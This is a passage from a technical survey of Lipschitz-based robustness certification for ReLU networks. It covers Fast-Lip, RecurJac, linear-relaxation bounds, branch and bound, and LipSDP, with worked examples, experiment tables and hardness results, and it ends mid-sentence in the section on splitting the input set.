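Fast-Lip first bounds every pre-activation with Fast-Lin, a companion algorithm that places each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines. Fast-Lin handles other norms without enclosing the input set in a box. For a first-layer neuron with weight row $w$, a perturbation of $p$-norm at most $R$ changes the pre-activation by at most $R\,\|w\|_q$. Fast-Lip then uses the bounds to sort the neurons into active, inactive and unstable.

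With one hidden layer and output weights $v_i$, the derivative of the margin with respect to input $k$ splits into two parts:

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_k} = \underbrace{\sum_{i\ \text{active}} v_i W_{ik}}_{C_k} \;+\; \sum_{i\ \text{unstable}} s_i\, v_i W_{ik}, \qquad s_i \in \{0,1\}.$$

The first part, $C_k$, is constant over the input set. The second part is at least $N_k$, the sum of its negative products $v_i W_{ik}$, and at most $P_k$, the sum of its positive ones. The derivative therefore lies in $[C_k + N_k,\, C_k + P_k]$.

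Deeper networks repeat the step. Suppose the algorithm has $C_{ik}$, $N_{ik}$ and $P_{ik}$ for every neuron $i$ of one layer. For neuron $j$ of the next layer, with weights $w_{ji}$ split by sign into $w_{ji}^+$ and $w_{ji}^-$, it computes

$$C'_{jk} = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} w_{ji}\, C_{ik},$$

$$N'_{jk} = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} \big(w_{ji}^+ N_{ik} + w_{ji}^- P_{ik}\big) + \sum_{i\ \text{unstable}} \big(w_{ji}^+ \min(C_{ik}+N_{ik},0) + w_{ji}^- \max(C_{ik}+P_{ik},0)\big).$$

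Swapping $w_{ji}^+$ and $w_{ji}^-$ in the second formula gives $P'_{jk}$. The constant part includes only the paths through active neurons at every layer. Everything else goes into the uncertain part.

On the small network with $R = 1$, the constant part of the final gradient is $(-1, 1)$, and the uncertain part lies between $(-2,-1)$ and $(0,2)$. Adding them gives the intervals $[-3,-1]$ and $[0,3]$, which match the forward rule's result. The two methods always agree because $C + N$ and $C + P$ follow the same recursion as the forward rule's lower and upper bounds, so keeping the constant part separate organizes the calculation but doesn't tighten the bounds.

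Weng and colleagues also describe a simpler bound for one hidden layer. It adds the norm of the constant part and the norm of each unstable neuron's contribution. By the triangle inequality, this sum is never smaller than Fast-Lip's $L$.

### The 2018 experiments

Weng and colleagues tested Fast-Lip on fully connected ReLU networks that classify MNIST handwritten digits and CIFAR photographs. Layer counts include the output layer, so a two-layer network has one hidden layer. Each figure below is an average over 100 test images, with a randomly chosen class as $j$ and perturbations measured in the maximum norm. The norm product is an older certificate that uses the product of the layers' matrix norms as a global Lipschitz constant. The attack column gives the size of perturbations that changed the prediction, so the true radius cannot be larger. Times are per image on one CPU core.

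| Network | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lin | Norm product | Attack | Fast-Lip time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers, width 1,024 | 0.0251 | 0.0308 | 0.0026 | 0.129 | 0.2 s |
| MNIST, 3 layers, width 1,024 | 0.0124 | 0.0222 | 0.00007 | 0.148 | 1.1 s |
| MNIST, 4 layers, width 1,024 | 0.0026 | 0.0082 | 0.00001 | 0.130 | 3.1 s |
| CIFAR, 5 layers, width 2,048 | 0.0003 | 0.0017 | below 0.00001 | 0.024 | 78 s |
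| CIFAR, 6 layers, width 2,048 | 0.00007 | 0.0009 | below 0.00001 | 0.019 | 119 s |
| CIFAR, 7 layers, width 1,024 | 0.00008 | 0.0013 | below 0.00001 | 0.022 | 29 s |

Fast-Lip's radius is 81% of Fast-Lin's on the two-layer network, 32% on the four-layer one and 6% on the seven-layer one.

For very small networks, the solver Reluplex also computed the exact radius. With 20 neurons per hidden layer, Fast-Lip certified a radius of 0.027 on a two-layer network and 0.014 on a three-layer one, while the exact values were 0.078 and 0.068. Fast-Lip took about 5 milliseconds per image on each network. Reluplex took 38 seconds on the first and 11.6 hours on the second.

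Fast-Lip did best on 1-norm perturbations of two-layer networks. At width 1,024 it certified a radius of 5.10, compared with 3.88 for Fast-Lin and 4.47 for a linear program that took 34 times as long as Fast-Lip. This is probably because two sources of looseness are absent. With one hidden layer, no slope repeats within a gradient entry, and for 1-norm perturbations, turning bounds on the entries into a bound on the gradient's norm adds no looseness.

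For Euclidean perturbations, the norm product sometimes certified a larger radius than Fast-Lip, even though the norm product is a global constant. The radius was 0.177 against Fast-Lip's 0.065 on the four-layer MNIST network, and 0.011 against 0.003 on the six-layer CIFAR network. The same happens in the small network, where each of the three weight matrices has a spectral norm (the most it can stretch a vector's Euclidean length) of $\sqrt2$. The product of these norms is 2.83, which gives a radius of 0.71. The forward rule's entrywise bounds give $\sqrt{3^2+3^2} = 4.24$ and a radius of 0.47. The norm product can do better because a matrix norm accounts for cancellation between a layer's weights, while entrywise bounds miss some of it.

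Adversarial training, which fits a network to perturbed images, raised Fast-Lip's average radius from 0.012 to 0.116 on the three-layer MNIST network and from 0.0015 to 0.050 on the four-layer network. Test accuracy fell only from 98.5% to 97.3% on the first and from 98.6% to 98.1% on the second.

### Why depth weakens it

Weng and colleagues attribute the decline to the last few layers, whose neurons are likely to be unstable. Instability loosens a gradient bound more than it loosens a bound on the output. For example, a neuron whose pre-activation lies in $[-0.01, 1]$ is almost always on, but its slope interval is $[0,1]$, the same as for a neuron that is off half the time. However, Fast-Lin's two lines for this neuron are less than 0.01 apart, so its value is known almost exactly.

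In deeper networks, the forward rule also repeats the slopes of early layers more often, which adds dependency loss. RecurJac later reduced this loss, but a ReLU that could switch within the input set still contributes its full slope interval.

### How hard the exact maximum is

For maximum-norm perturbations, the exact constant is the largest sum of the gradient's absolute entries, which the Max-Cut result mentioned earlier makes hard to find even with one hidden layer. The difficulty comes from the absolute values, each of which equals the entry times a sign $t_k = \pm 1$:

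$$\sum_k \Big|\sum_i s_i\, v_i W_{ik}\Big| = \max_{t}\; \sum_i \sum_k s_i\, v_i W_{ik}\, t_k .$$

If either the signs or the slopes are fixed, the best choice of the other is easy to find. Finding both together is the bilinear problem $x^T M y$ from the previous section, which made a single gradient entry hard to bound exactly with two hidden layers. Taking the norm therefore makes exact bounding harder in the same way that adding a layer does.

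Virmaux and Scaman, in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018), proved the corresponding result for the Euclidean norm, that deciding whether the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network with one hidden layer is at most a given number is NP-hard. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) extends this to every $p$-norm. It also shows that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that certain logic problems need exponential time, the running time is at least a power of the network's size, with an exponent that grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

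Computing the Lipschitz constant is easy for a network with one input variable and one hidden layer, because a program can list the kinks in order and compute the slope between them. For deeper networks with one input variable, *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) proves that it is NP-hard even to approximate the constant within a factor of 22/21.

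Approximation is no easier in general. Jordan and Dimakis, in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020), showed under the same hypothesis that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor much better than the size of the network. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* shows that guaranteeing any multiplicative factor is NP-hard for networks with two hidden layers. Unless P = NP, every polynomial-time method, including Fast-Lip, must therefore be arbitrarily loose on some networks.

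Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the true radius for 1-norm perturbations within a factor of $0.99 \ln n$, where $n$ is the number of neurons. This limit also applies to methods that bound the output directly.

### Lipschitz certificates in 2025 and 2026

Much of the work on Lipschitz certificates now goes into designing networks whose constant is known in advance. Brau and colleagues argue that a better estimate of an ordinary network's constant is not enough for a useful certificate, because training never pushed the decision boundary away from the data. They describe building the network from layers with Lipschitz constant 1, which keeps the whole network's constant at most 1, and training it for large margins. The certified radius for Euclidean perturbations is then the margin divided by $\sqrt2$, which takes one forward pass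 to compute.

The main criticism of this approach has been its poor performance on large datasets such as ImageNet. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales the approach to networks with billions of parameters. On ImageNet, it reports gains over prior work of 8% at a Euclidean radius of 1 and 3% at a radius of 36/255.

The network's training affects how these certificates compare with direct output bounds. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) tested Euclidean perturbations on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks trained to have small Lipschitz constants. Lipschitz certificates verified far more images than several established methods that propagate linear bounds to the output. This may be partly because those methods enclose sets of inputs in boxes, and the smallest box around a Euclidean ball in 784 dimensions has corners 28 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. The paper's own method adds information about the ball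 to the linear bounds, and it was consistently tighter than the Lipschitz certificates, even on these networks.

Both Lipschitz certificates and the original SDP-CROWN do worse on networks trained without such a constraint. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) extends SDP-CROWN and certifies a nontrivial share of images on every unconstrained network it tests. So bounding the output directly is currently the better choice for ordinary networks, as it already was for deep networks in 2018 with Fast-Lin.

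Lipschitz certificates still have the advantage of speed and simplicity. The procedure is short enough for a computer to check a proof of its correctness. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) gives such a proof for bounds built from matrix norms, and reports finding subtle bugs in another group's earlier implementation.

A certifier that has been proved correct can still fail if the proof assumes exact arithmetic. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) constructs counterexamples to certificates from such a program, which arise because the deployed network rounds its results. Someone who controls the weights can make the program issue false certificates for ordinary test images. Murray's own certifier also bounds the rounding error and still takes milliseconds per image. Fast-Lip's guarantee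 assumes exact arithmetic too, so a sound implementation would have to account for rounding both in its own bounds and in the network it certifies.

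## RecurJac and linear relaxation: tighter bounds from shared slopes

The forward rule, the backward rule and Fast-Lip pass a lower and an upper bound on each derivative from one layer to the next. These bounds don't record which slopes produced them, so a later step can treat the same neuron as both on and off. Two methods keep some of the lost information. When a derivative's sign is known, RecurJac uses it to determine which slope matters. A 2022 method carries linear formulas through the chain rule instead of intervals.

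### A known sign settles a slope

In the small network, with $a$ and $b$ again the uncertain slopes in layers 1 and 2, the backward rule evaluates

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_1} = a(b-1) - (b+1)$$

and gets $[-3,-1]$, with a different $b$ in each term at the lower end. But $b-1$, the derivative of the output with respect to the first neuron of layer 1, is never positive. Whatever $b$ is, the expression is therefore smallest at $a = 1$ and largest at $a = 0$. Substituting these values gives

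$$(b-1)-(b+1) = -2 \;\le\; \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_1} \;\le\; -(b+1) \le -1 .$$

In the lower bound, $b$ cancels. By the same substitution, $\partial y/\partial x_2 = a(b-1)+(b+1)$ lies between $2b$ and $b+1$, and therefore in $[0,2]$. Both intervals are exact if the slopes can vary freely. The forward and backward rules did not find the first interval's lower end of $-2$.

### The split and the merged weights

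Zhang and colleagues turn this into an algorithm for any depth. It treats each output separately, so take a single output. Let $g_r$ be its derivative with respect to the value of neuron $r$ in layer $l$, with bounds $\ell_r \le g_r \le u_r$ from the previous step. Let $s_r$ be the neuron's slope and $w_{rk}$ the entries of $W_l$. The derivative with respect to neuron $k$ one layer down is

$$\sum_r g_r\, s_r\, w_{rk}.$$

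RecurJac splits this sum by what it knows about the sign of $g_r$. If $\ell_r < 0 < u_r$, the sign is unknown and RecurJac does what the backward rule does. Both ends use the largest slope, so these neurons contribute at least

$$\sum_{w_{rk}>0} \overline s_r\, \ell_r\, w_{rk} + \sum_{w_{rk}<0} \overline s_r\, u_r\, w_{rk},$$

and swapping $\ell_r$ and $u_r$ gives the most they can contribute.

If $g_r$ cannot change sign, then neither can $g_r w_{rk}$. For a lower bound, let $s^*_{rk}$ be the low end of the slope interval where this product is nonnegative and the high end where it is nonpositive. Then $g_r s_r w_{rk} \ge g_r s^*_{rk} w_{rk}$. The slope has become a constant, and $g_r$ is still an exact quantity that no interval has replaced yet. By the chain rule it equals $\sum_i h_i t_i v_{ir}$, where $h_i$ is the output's derivative with respect to neuron $i$ of layer $l+1$, $t_i$ is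 that neuron's slope and $v_{ir}$ are the entries of $W_{l+1}$. Inserting this and collecting the constants gives the lower bound

$$\sum_i h_i\, t_i\, m_{ik}, \qquad m_{ik} = \sum_{r\ \text{known}} v_{ir}\, s^*_{rk}\, w_{rk}.$$

The numbers $m_{ik}$ form a merged weight matrix. The new sum has the same form as the old one but no longer includes layer $l$, so it corresponds to a network with one fewer layer. RecurJac applies the same split to that network, using the bounds on the $h_i$ that it computed before reaching layer $l$. The recursion ends at the last hidden layer, where the derivatives are the output weights and all signs are known. The upper bound needs a second merged matrix with the opposite choice of slopes.

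In code, `bound(l, M)` returns bounds on the entries of $B_l D_l M$ for one output:

```
bound(l, M):
    for neurons r of layer l with a known sign:
        P = row r of M, times the slopes that minimize each term
        Q = row r of M, times the slopes that maximize each term
    for the other neurons: zero rows in P and Q
    if l = H-1: return W_H P, W_H Q
    lo, hi = backward rule on the neurons of unknown sign
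    return lo + lower end of bound(l+1, W_{l+1} P),
           hi + upper end of bound(l+1, W_{l+1} Q)
```

The main program calls `bound(l, W_l)` for $l = H-1$ down to 1, and each call supplies the signs for the next.

For the small network, both weights on the unstable neuron of layer 1 are positive, so both lower ends use $a = 1$ and both upper ends use $a = 0$. The merged matrices are

$$W_2 \begin{pmatrix} 1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2\\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 \begin{pmatrix} 0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1\\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

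Multiplying each by the scaled output weights $(b, -1)$ gives $(-2,\, 2b)$ and $(-b-1,\, b+1)$. The entries of the first pair have minimums $-2$ and 0, and the entries of the second have maximums $-1$ and 2.

If every derivative has a known sign at every layer, RecurJac returns the exact range for free slopes. The signs are all known on the four networks in the earlier comparison of the forward and backward rules, including those where one rule was exact and the other loose. They cannot always be known, because bounding an entry exactly is NP-hard with two hidden layers. That result relies on the bilinear problem $x^T M y$, where the coefficient of $x_i$ is entry $i$ of $My$, and its sign depends on $y$.

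Zhang and colleagues state that RecurJac needs at most $H$ times as much computation as Fast-Lip for a network with $H$ layers, because each layer requires a recursion through all the later ones. On their ten-layer CIFAR network, RecurJac took about four times as long, at 10.5 seconds compared with 2.4 seconds for the faster method (the paper prints "FastLin" here, presumably for Fast-Lip). The factor can be larger when RecurJac is compared with the plain backward rule for one output, because that rule multiplies a row by a matrix at each layer, while merging multiplies two full matrices.

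### Using signs in the Lipschitz constant

Known signs also tighten the bound on the gradient's norm. For perturbations in the maximum norm, Fast-Lip adds up the largest absolute value of each gradient entry, even though these maxima may require different slopes. If an entry has a known sign, its absolute value is the entry or its negative. RecurJac therefore adds all such entries into one linear combination, which amounts to combining columns of $W_1$, and bounds that combination. It still maximizes the absolute value of each entry of unknown sign separately.

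In the small network the first derivative is never positive and the second never negative, so the sum is $\partial y/\partial x_2 - \partial y/\partial x_1$. The second column of $W_1$ minus the first is $(0, -2)$. The unstable neuron of layer 1 has weight zero in this combination and drops out, which leaves

$$-2 \times (-b-1) = 2(b+1).$$

If $b$ can be anywhere in $[0,1]$, this gives a constant of 4, the same as adding the separate maxima. But the neuron behind $b$ is off throughout the box, and using this fact lowers the combined bound to 2, which is the true constant. Adding the separate maxima still gives 3, even with the exact range of each entry. Using the combined bound instead of that sum raises the certified radius from 0.67 to 1.

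Zhang and colleagues also improve the certificate itself. The usual formula multiplies the distance by one constant that holds for the whole input set, but close to the original input fewer neurons are unstable and the constant is smaller. If $L(t)$ is a local Lipschitz constant for the set of radius $t$ around $x_0$, the margin falls by at most

$$\int_0^R L(t)\,dt \;\le\; R\,L(R)$$

within distance $R$. To compute it, one cuts $[0,R]$ into short segments and uses the constant at the outer end of each, which keeps the bound sound because $L(t)$ never decreases.

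For the small network with IBP, the first neuron of layer 2 is inactive up to $t = 0.5$, so $L(t)$ is 2 up to that point and 4 beyond it. The margin at the centre is 2. It can fall by at most 1 over the first 0.5 of distance and by at most 1 more over the next 0.25, so the certified radius is 0.75. A single constant certifies a radius of at most 0.5 for any $R$.

### What RecurJac achieved in 2018

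Zhang and colleagues compared the Lipschitz constants from RecurJac and Fast-Lip on ReLU and leaky ReLU networks of seven and ten layers, around one randomly chosen image per dataset, and reported the results only as curves. RecurJac's constants were far lower over small input sets, by up to two orders of magnitude according to the paper's introduction. As the input set grew, the number of unstable neurons rose, and so did the constant, until the constant levelled off at a value that holds for all inputs. That value was still orders of magnitude below the product of the layers' norms.

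The gains in certified radius were smaller. The table gives averages over 100 MNIST images for maximum-norm perturbations, on fully connected ReLU networks with 1,024 neurons per hidden layer. The runner-up target is the class with the second-highest score, which is usually the easiest to switch to.

| Network and training | Target class | RecurJac | Fast-Lip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, ordinary | runner-up | 0.0226 | 0.0180 |
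| 3 layers, ordinary | random | 0.0287 | 0.0237 |
| 3 layers, adversarial | runner-up | 0.1157 | 0.0964 |
| 4 layers, ordinary | runner-up | 0.0210 | 0.0160 |
| 4 layers, ordinary | random | 0.0240 | 0.0188 |
| 4 layers, adversarial | runner-up | 0.0735 | 0.0423 |

For the runner-up target, RecurJac's radius is 25% larger on the ordinary three-layer network and 31% larger on the four-layer one. With adversarial training, the gains are 20% and 74%. The gap is much smaller than in the Lipschitz comparison, probably because these networks are shallower.

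Fast-Lip's radii here are well above the 0.0124 and 0.0026 that Weng and colleagues reported for a random target at the same depth and width. The networks differ, and tighter pre-activation bounds and the integral probably account for much of the remaining gap. RecurJac's pre-activation bounds came from CROWN, a linear relaxation method that also handles activation functions other than ReLU.

Zhang and colleagues also searched for regions without stationary points, which are inputs where the whole gradient is zero. A region has none if the bounds on at least one gradient entry exclude zero. They trained MNIST networks with 2 to 10 layers, 20 neurons per hidden layer and leaky ReLU with $\alpha = 0.3$. For each of 500 images of the digit 1, they recorded the largest radius at which at least one entry of the gradient of the digit-1 score kept its sign.

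The two-layer network had no stationary point in its domain, a result that leaky ReLU makes possible. If the positive terms in a gradient entry add up to $P$ and the negative terms to $-N$, the entry is at least $0.3P - N$ for every input. The gradient is therefore never zero if $P$ is more than $10/3$ times $N$ for at least one pixel. With plain ReLU, all unstable slopes can be zero at once, so the bounds on every entry over the whole domain would usually include zero.

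The average radius shrank steadily as the networks got deeper. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the closest adversarial example becomes harder to find by optimization. But the bounds also loosen with depth, so some of the decline may come from RecurJac rather than the networks. The method can stop finding a fixed sign before the radius is large enough for a stationary point to appear.

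### Linear bounds where the sign is unknown

RecurJac gains nothing over the backward rule for a neuron whose derivative can have either sign. One changed weight in the small network produces such a neuron. Double the output weight on the first neuron of layer 2, so that $W_3 = (2, -1)$. The slope intervals stay the same, because they depend only on earlier layers, but the derivative of the output with respect to the first neuron of layer 1 becomes $g = 2b - 1$, which lies in $[-1,1]$. Then

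$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_1} = a(2b-1) - (2b+1).$$

RecurJac bounds the first term by $[-1,1]$ and the second by $[-3,-1]$, which gives $[-4,0]$. The four corners of the unit square give $-1$, $-3$, $-2$ and $-2$, so the exact range for free slopes is $[-3,-1]$.

In *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, Shi, Wang and colleagues recover part of this loss by bounding the product of slope and derivative with lines that still depend on the derivative. Let $s$ be a slope in $[0,1]$ and $g$ an incoming derivative in $[\ell, u]$, with $\ell < 0 < u$. The product $sg$ lies between 0 and $g$, so

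$$\min(g, 0) \;\le\; s\,g \;\le\; \max(g, 0).$$

The upper limit is the ReLU function applied to $g$, and the lower limit is the same function flipped, $-\max(-g, 0)$. So a standard way of relaxing a ReLU in bounds on neuron values works here too. The function $\max(g,0)$ is convex, so the straight line through its values at $\ell$ and $u$ lies above it. The other function is concave, so the corresponding line lies below it. This gives

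$$\frac{\ell\,(u-g)}{u-\ell} \;\le\; s\,g \;\le\; \frac{u\,(g-\ell)}{u-\ell}.$$

In the example $\ell = -1$ and $u = 1$, so the bounds on $ag$ are $\tfrac12(g-1)$ and $\tfrac12(g+1)$. With $g = 2b-1$ these become $b-1$ and $b$, and therefore

$$-b-2 \;\le\; \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_1} \;\le\; -b-1 .$$

The result is $[-3,-1]$, which is exact. The two terms share the slope $b$, and part of it can cancel because the linear bounds still contain $b$. Replacing $ag$ by the constants $-1$ and 1 prevents this cancellation.

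No other pair of lines gives tighter bounds. Any linear upper bound must be at least 0 at $g = \ell$, where the slope could be 0, and at least $u$ at $g = u$, where the slope could be 1. It therefore lies on or above the line through $(\ell, 0)$ and $(u, u)$ for every $g$ in $[\ell, u]$. The same reasoning applies to the lower bound. The area between the two lines is $\tfrac12(u-\ell)^2$, half the area of the box given by interval bounds on $g$ and $sg$.

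The relaxation is optimal for one neuron whose slope and incoming derivative vary independently, but it can still be loose across a network. For activations other than ReLU, the slope interval $[\underline s, \overline s]$ replaces $[0,1]$, and the upper limit becomes $\max(\underline s\, g,\, \overline s\, g)$, which has the same bent shape as leaky ReLU.

### The chain rule as a network of its own

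To use the linear bounds at every layer, Shi and colleagues write the gradient calculation as a second computational graph. The original graph computes the pre-activations. The second graph starts from the output weights, multiplies by each layer's slopes and weights in turn, and ends with the norm of the gradient. The two graphs are connected because the slopes depend on the pre-activations.

Linear bound propagation then works from the end of this second graph to its start. It first replaces the norm by a linear function of the gradient's entries. The absolute value is convex, so for an entry in $[\ell, u]$ it lies on or below the line joining its endpoint values, $|\ell|$ and $|u|$. Next it writes each entry using the products of slopes and derivatives in layer 1, and replaces each product by one of its two lines, depending on the sign of the product's coefficient. This leaves a linear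 function of the derivatives with respect to layer 1. The same replacement then removes the slopes of layer 2, and so on, until only the output weights remain. These are constants, so the final expression is a number.

The lines require bounds $\ell$ and $u$ on each intermediate derivative. The program gets these by starting the same propagation at that derivative instead of at the norm.

RecurJac is this procedure with looser linear bounds. If $g \ge 0$ and the slope $s$ lies in $[0,1]$, the bounds are $0 \le sg \le g$, which fix the slope at 0 for the lower bound and 1 for the upper. Substituting the next layer's formula for $g$ then multiplies the chosen slope into the weights, which is RecurJac's merging step. Where the sign of $g$ is unknown, RecurJac uses the constant bounds $\ell \le sg \le u$. Shi and colleagues prove by induction over the layers that their framework with these constant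 bounds returns the same bounds as RecurJac, provided both start from the same slope intervals.

RecurJac also loses tightness in a way that is easy to avoid, because it uses the horizontal lines whenever the sign of $g$ is unknown, even if the slope is certain. For example, raising the first bias of layer 1 to 2 in the network with the doubled output weight makes $a = 1$. The derivative is then $(2b-1)-(2b+1) = -2$ for every $b$, but RecurJac still returns $[-4,0]$. The newer method doesn't relax the product when the slope is certain, so it returns exactly $-2$.

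### Branch and bound

Even the best possible bounds that treat the slopes as independent can be tightened when the slopes depend on each other. Shi and colleagues add branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases and bounds each one separately. Each case fixes the sign of one unstable neuron's pre-activation, so the neuron's slope is 0 in one branch and 1 in the other. The worse of the two results is a sound bound for both branches together.

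The program keeps a pool of cases and always splits those with the loosest bounds. To choose a neuron to split, it estimates how much each split would help by multiplying the area between the neuron's two lines, $\tfrac12(u-\ell)^2$, by the neuron's coefficient in the final bound. It stops at a time limit or when no unstable neurons are left.

A split leaves the pre-activation bounds of the other neurons unchanged, which limits how tight the result can get. On the original small network, splitting on both unstable neurons gives four cases. In the two cases where the layer-2 neuron is on, the gradient is $(-2,2)$ and the constant is 4. No input in the box turns that neuron on, so these two cases are impossible and the true constant is 2, but the search cannot discard them.

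This probably explains some of the experimental results. On one three-layer network, the search ended after 13.5 seconds, well before its 60-second limit, with a constant of 15.82, compared with the exact value of 15.71.

### Tightness and running time

The first set of experiments uses small classifiers with 16 inputs, so that exact methods can run. LipMIP, the method of Jordan and Dimakis, encodes the network and its slopes as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. It returns the exact Lipschitz constant if it finishes. LipBaB combines interval bounds with branch and bound. The table gives bounds on the local Lipschitz constant in the maximum norm for three-layer networks, with running times in seconds. LipMIP had a time limit of 1,000 seconds.

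| Method | Width 32 | Width 64 | Width 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm product | 24.3 | 33.0 | 49.4 |
| LipMIP | 12.13 (16 s) | 102.6 (timeout) | 456.9 (timeout) |
| LipBaB | 12.13 (3 s) | 30.6 (63 s) | 73.7 (61 s) |
| RecurJac | 12.38 (17 s) | 20.3 (17 s) | 47.2 (17 s) |
| Linear relaxation | 12.28 (7 s) | 17.5 (6 s) | 35.7 (7 s) |
| Linear relaxation, branching | 12.13 (8 s) | 16.3 (14 s) | 28.7 (60 s) |

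At width 32 all the local methods are within about 2% of the exact value. The differences grow with width, and much faster with depth. On an eight-layer network of width 32, RecurJac's bound was 195, worse than the norm product of 181. The linear relaxation gave 35.6 in 22 seconds, and branching lowered this to 30.3. RecurJac probably does worse on deep networks because more derivatives have an unknown sign, so it falls back on plain intervals at layer after layer.

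In one result, on a two-layer network, RecurJac gave a tighter bound (15.45) than the linear relaxation without branching (16.00). The exact value was 15.42. With one hidden layer and the same slope intervals, the linear bounds cannot be looser than RecurJac's, so the two programs probably used different pre-activation bounds.

The second set uses image classifiers and averages results over 100 test images. The fully connected MNIST network has 20 neurons in each hidden layer. The convolutional networks have two or four convolutional layers, with 8 filters each on MNIST and 32 on the other datasets, followed by a hidden layer of 100 or 256 neurons and the output layer. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of the ImageNet photograph collection.

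| Network | Norm product | RecurJac | Linear relaxation | Time of linear relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 | 5 s |
| MNIST, 2 convolutional layers | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 8 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2 convolutional layers | 1.7 million | 79,275 | 18,638 | 11 s |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million | 30 s |
| TinyImageNet, 2 convolutional layers | 1.5 million | 24,032 | 4,557 | 95 s |
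| TinyImageNet, 4 convolutional layers | 87 million | 714,189 | 25,096 | 137 s |

The linear relaxation's bounds are tighter than RecurJac's by a factor of 1.6 on the smallest network and 28 on the largest. RecurJac's original program could not handle the four larger networks, so Shi and colleagues computed RecurJac's bounds by using its horizontal lines in their own software.

Whether the linear relaxation's tighter bounds take longer to compute than RecurJac's depends on the architecture. On the fully connected MNIST network, RecurJac took 0.22 seconds per image and the linear relaxation took 4.95, about 22 times as long. Branching for up to a minute then reduced the bound on the constant from 688 to 397. On the convolutional MNIST network, RecurJac took 115 seconds and the linear relaxation took 8, because RecurJac's program had to convert the convolutions into large ordinary weight matrices.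 A minute of branching lowered the bound there only from 5,473 to 5,459. Shi and colleagues did not use branching on the larger networks.

These constants are still far too large for useful robustness certificates on the deeper networks. With a constant of 1.05 million for the margin, a margin of 10 certifies changes of up to about 0.00001 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, which is much less than the smallest step in an 8-bit image, about 0.004.

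### Proving monotonicity

The same bounds can show that a network's output always rises with some input. This requires only the sign of a derivative, which takes less precision to determine than a norm. Shi and colleagues trained a network with four layers and 512 neurons per hidden layer on the Adult dataset to predict from census data whether a person has a high income. For each of 100 people, they varied one feature over all its values in the dataset, held the others fixed, and checked whether the derivative of the high-income score with respect to that feature kept its sign.

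| Feature | RecurJac proves rising | Linear relaxation proves rising |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 32% | 40% |
| Education | 55% | 58% |
| Capital gain | 0% | 5% |
| Capital loss | 4% | 7% |
| Hours per week | 95% | 98% |

Neither method proved that the score falls with any feature for any person, so the remaining cases are undecided. The result also applies to only one person and one feature at a time, so it doesn't show that the score rises with age if working hours change as well.

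### Keeping the shared slopes in a semidefinite program

Methods other than bound propagation can also keep track of shared slopes. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* covers one of them, LipSDP (Fazlyab et al., 2019), which bounds the Lipschitz constant for Euclidean distances. LipSDP compares two inputs by looking at the differences between them at each point in the network.

For a network with one hidden ReLU layer, let $\Delta x$ be the difference between the inputs, $\Delta z_i$ and $\Delta a_i$ the resulting differences in neuron $i$'s pre-activation and value, and $\Delta y$ the difference in the output. A ReLU's value moves in the same direction as its pre-activation and never by more, so

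$$\Delta a_i\,(\Delta z_i - \Delta a_i) \ge 0 .$$

LipSDP looks for nonnegative multipliers $\lambda_i$ and the smallest number $t$ such that

$$\|\Delta y\|^2 + 2\sum_i \lambda_i\, \Delta a_i\,(\Delta z_i - \Delta a_i) \;\le\; t\,\|\Delta x\|^2$$

for all values of $\Delta x$ and $\Delta a$, with $\Delta z = W_1 \Delta x$ and $\Delta y = W_2 \Delta a$. The sum is nonnegative for any actual pair of inputs, so $\sqrt t$ is a valid Lipschitz constant. Both sides are quadratic in the differences, which makes the search a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem with efficient solvers. Each neuron has a single difference $\Delta a_i$ that every weight leaving it uses, so the program cannot treat one neuron as on and off at once.

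Shi and colleagues included LipSDP in their tests, although converting its result to the maximum norm multiplies it by the square root of the number of inputs. It still gave the best bound in one case, a three-layer network of width 64 with an input radius of 0.2. LipSDP's constant there was 27.3, while the linear relaxation gave 40.3, and 32.7 after a minute of branching. LipSDP's constant holds for all inputs, so it doesn't grow with the input set as bounds based on slope intervals do.

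The program becomes slow as networks grow. It took 11 seconds at width 32, 103 seconds at width 64, and gave no result within 1,000 seconds at width 128. All the image networks were too large for it. The linear relaxation can handle those networks, but Shi and colleagues say it still does not work well on networks with tens of convolutional layers on ImageNet. They also developed it only for the maximum norm, and expect that its bounds may be much looser for Euclidean perturbations.

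## Splitting the input set: ReluVal and certified function norms

RecurJac, the linear relaxation and LipSDP tighten the bounds by tracking the slopes more precisely. Another way to tighten them is to split the input box into smaller boxes, bound the gradient on each, and take the smallest lower bound and the largest upper bound. The result is sound for the original box because every input in it lies in one of the smaller boxes. Splitting works with any of the methods described so far, but the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the input dimension.

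### Cutting the small network's box

A smaller box gives narrower pre-activation intervals, so more ReLU pre-activations keep the same sign throughout the box. The gradient calculation then has fewer uncertain slopes, which can also reduce dependency loss.

Cut the small network's box at $x_2 = 0$. In the lower half, $x_1 + x_2$ lies in $[-2,1]$ and $x_1 - x_2 + 3$ lies in $[2,5]$. IBP bounds the first pre-activation of layer 2 by $[0-5+1,\; 1-2+1] = [-4,0]$, so that neuron is now inactive. The forward rule then gives

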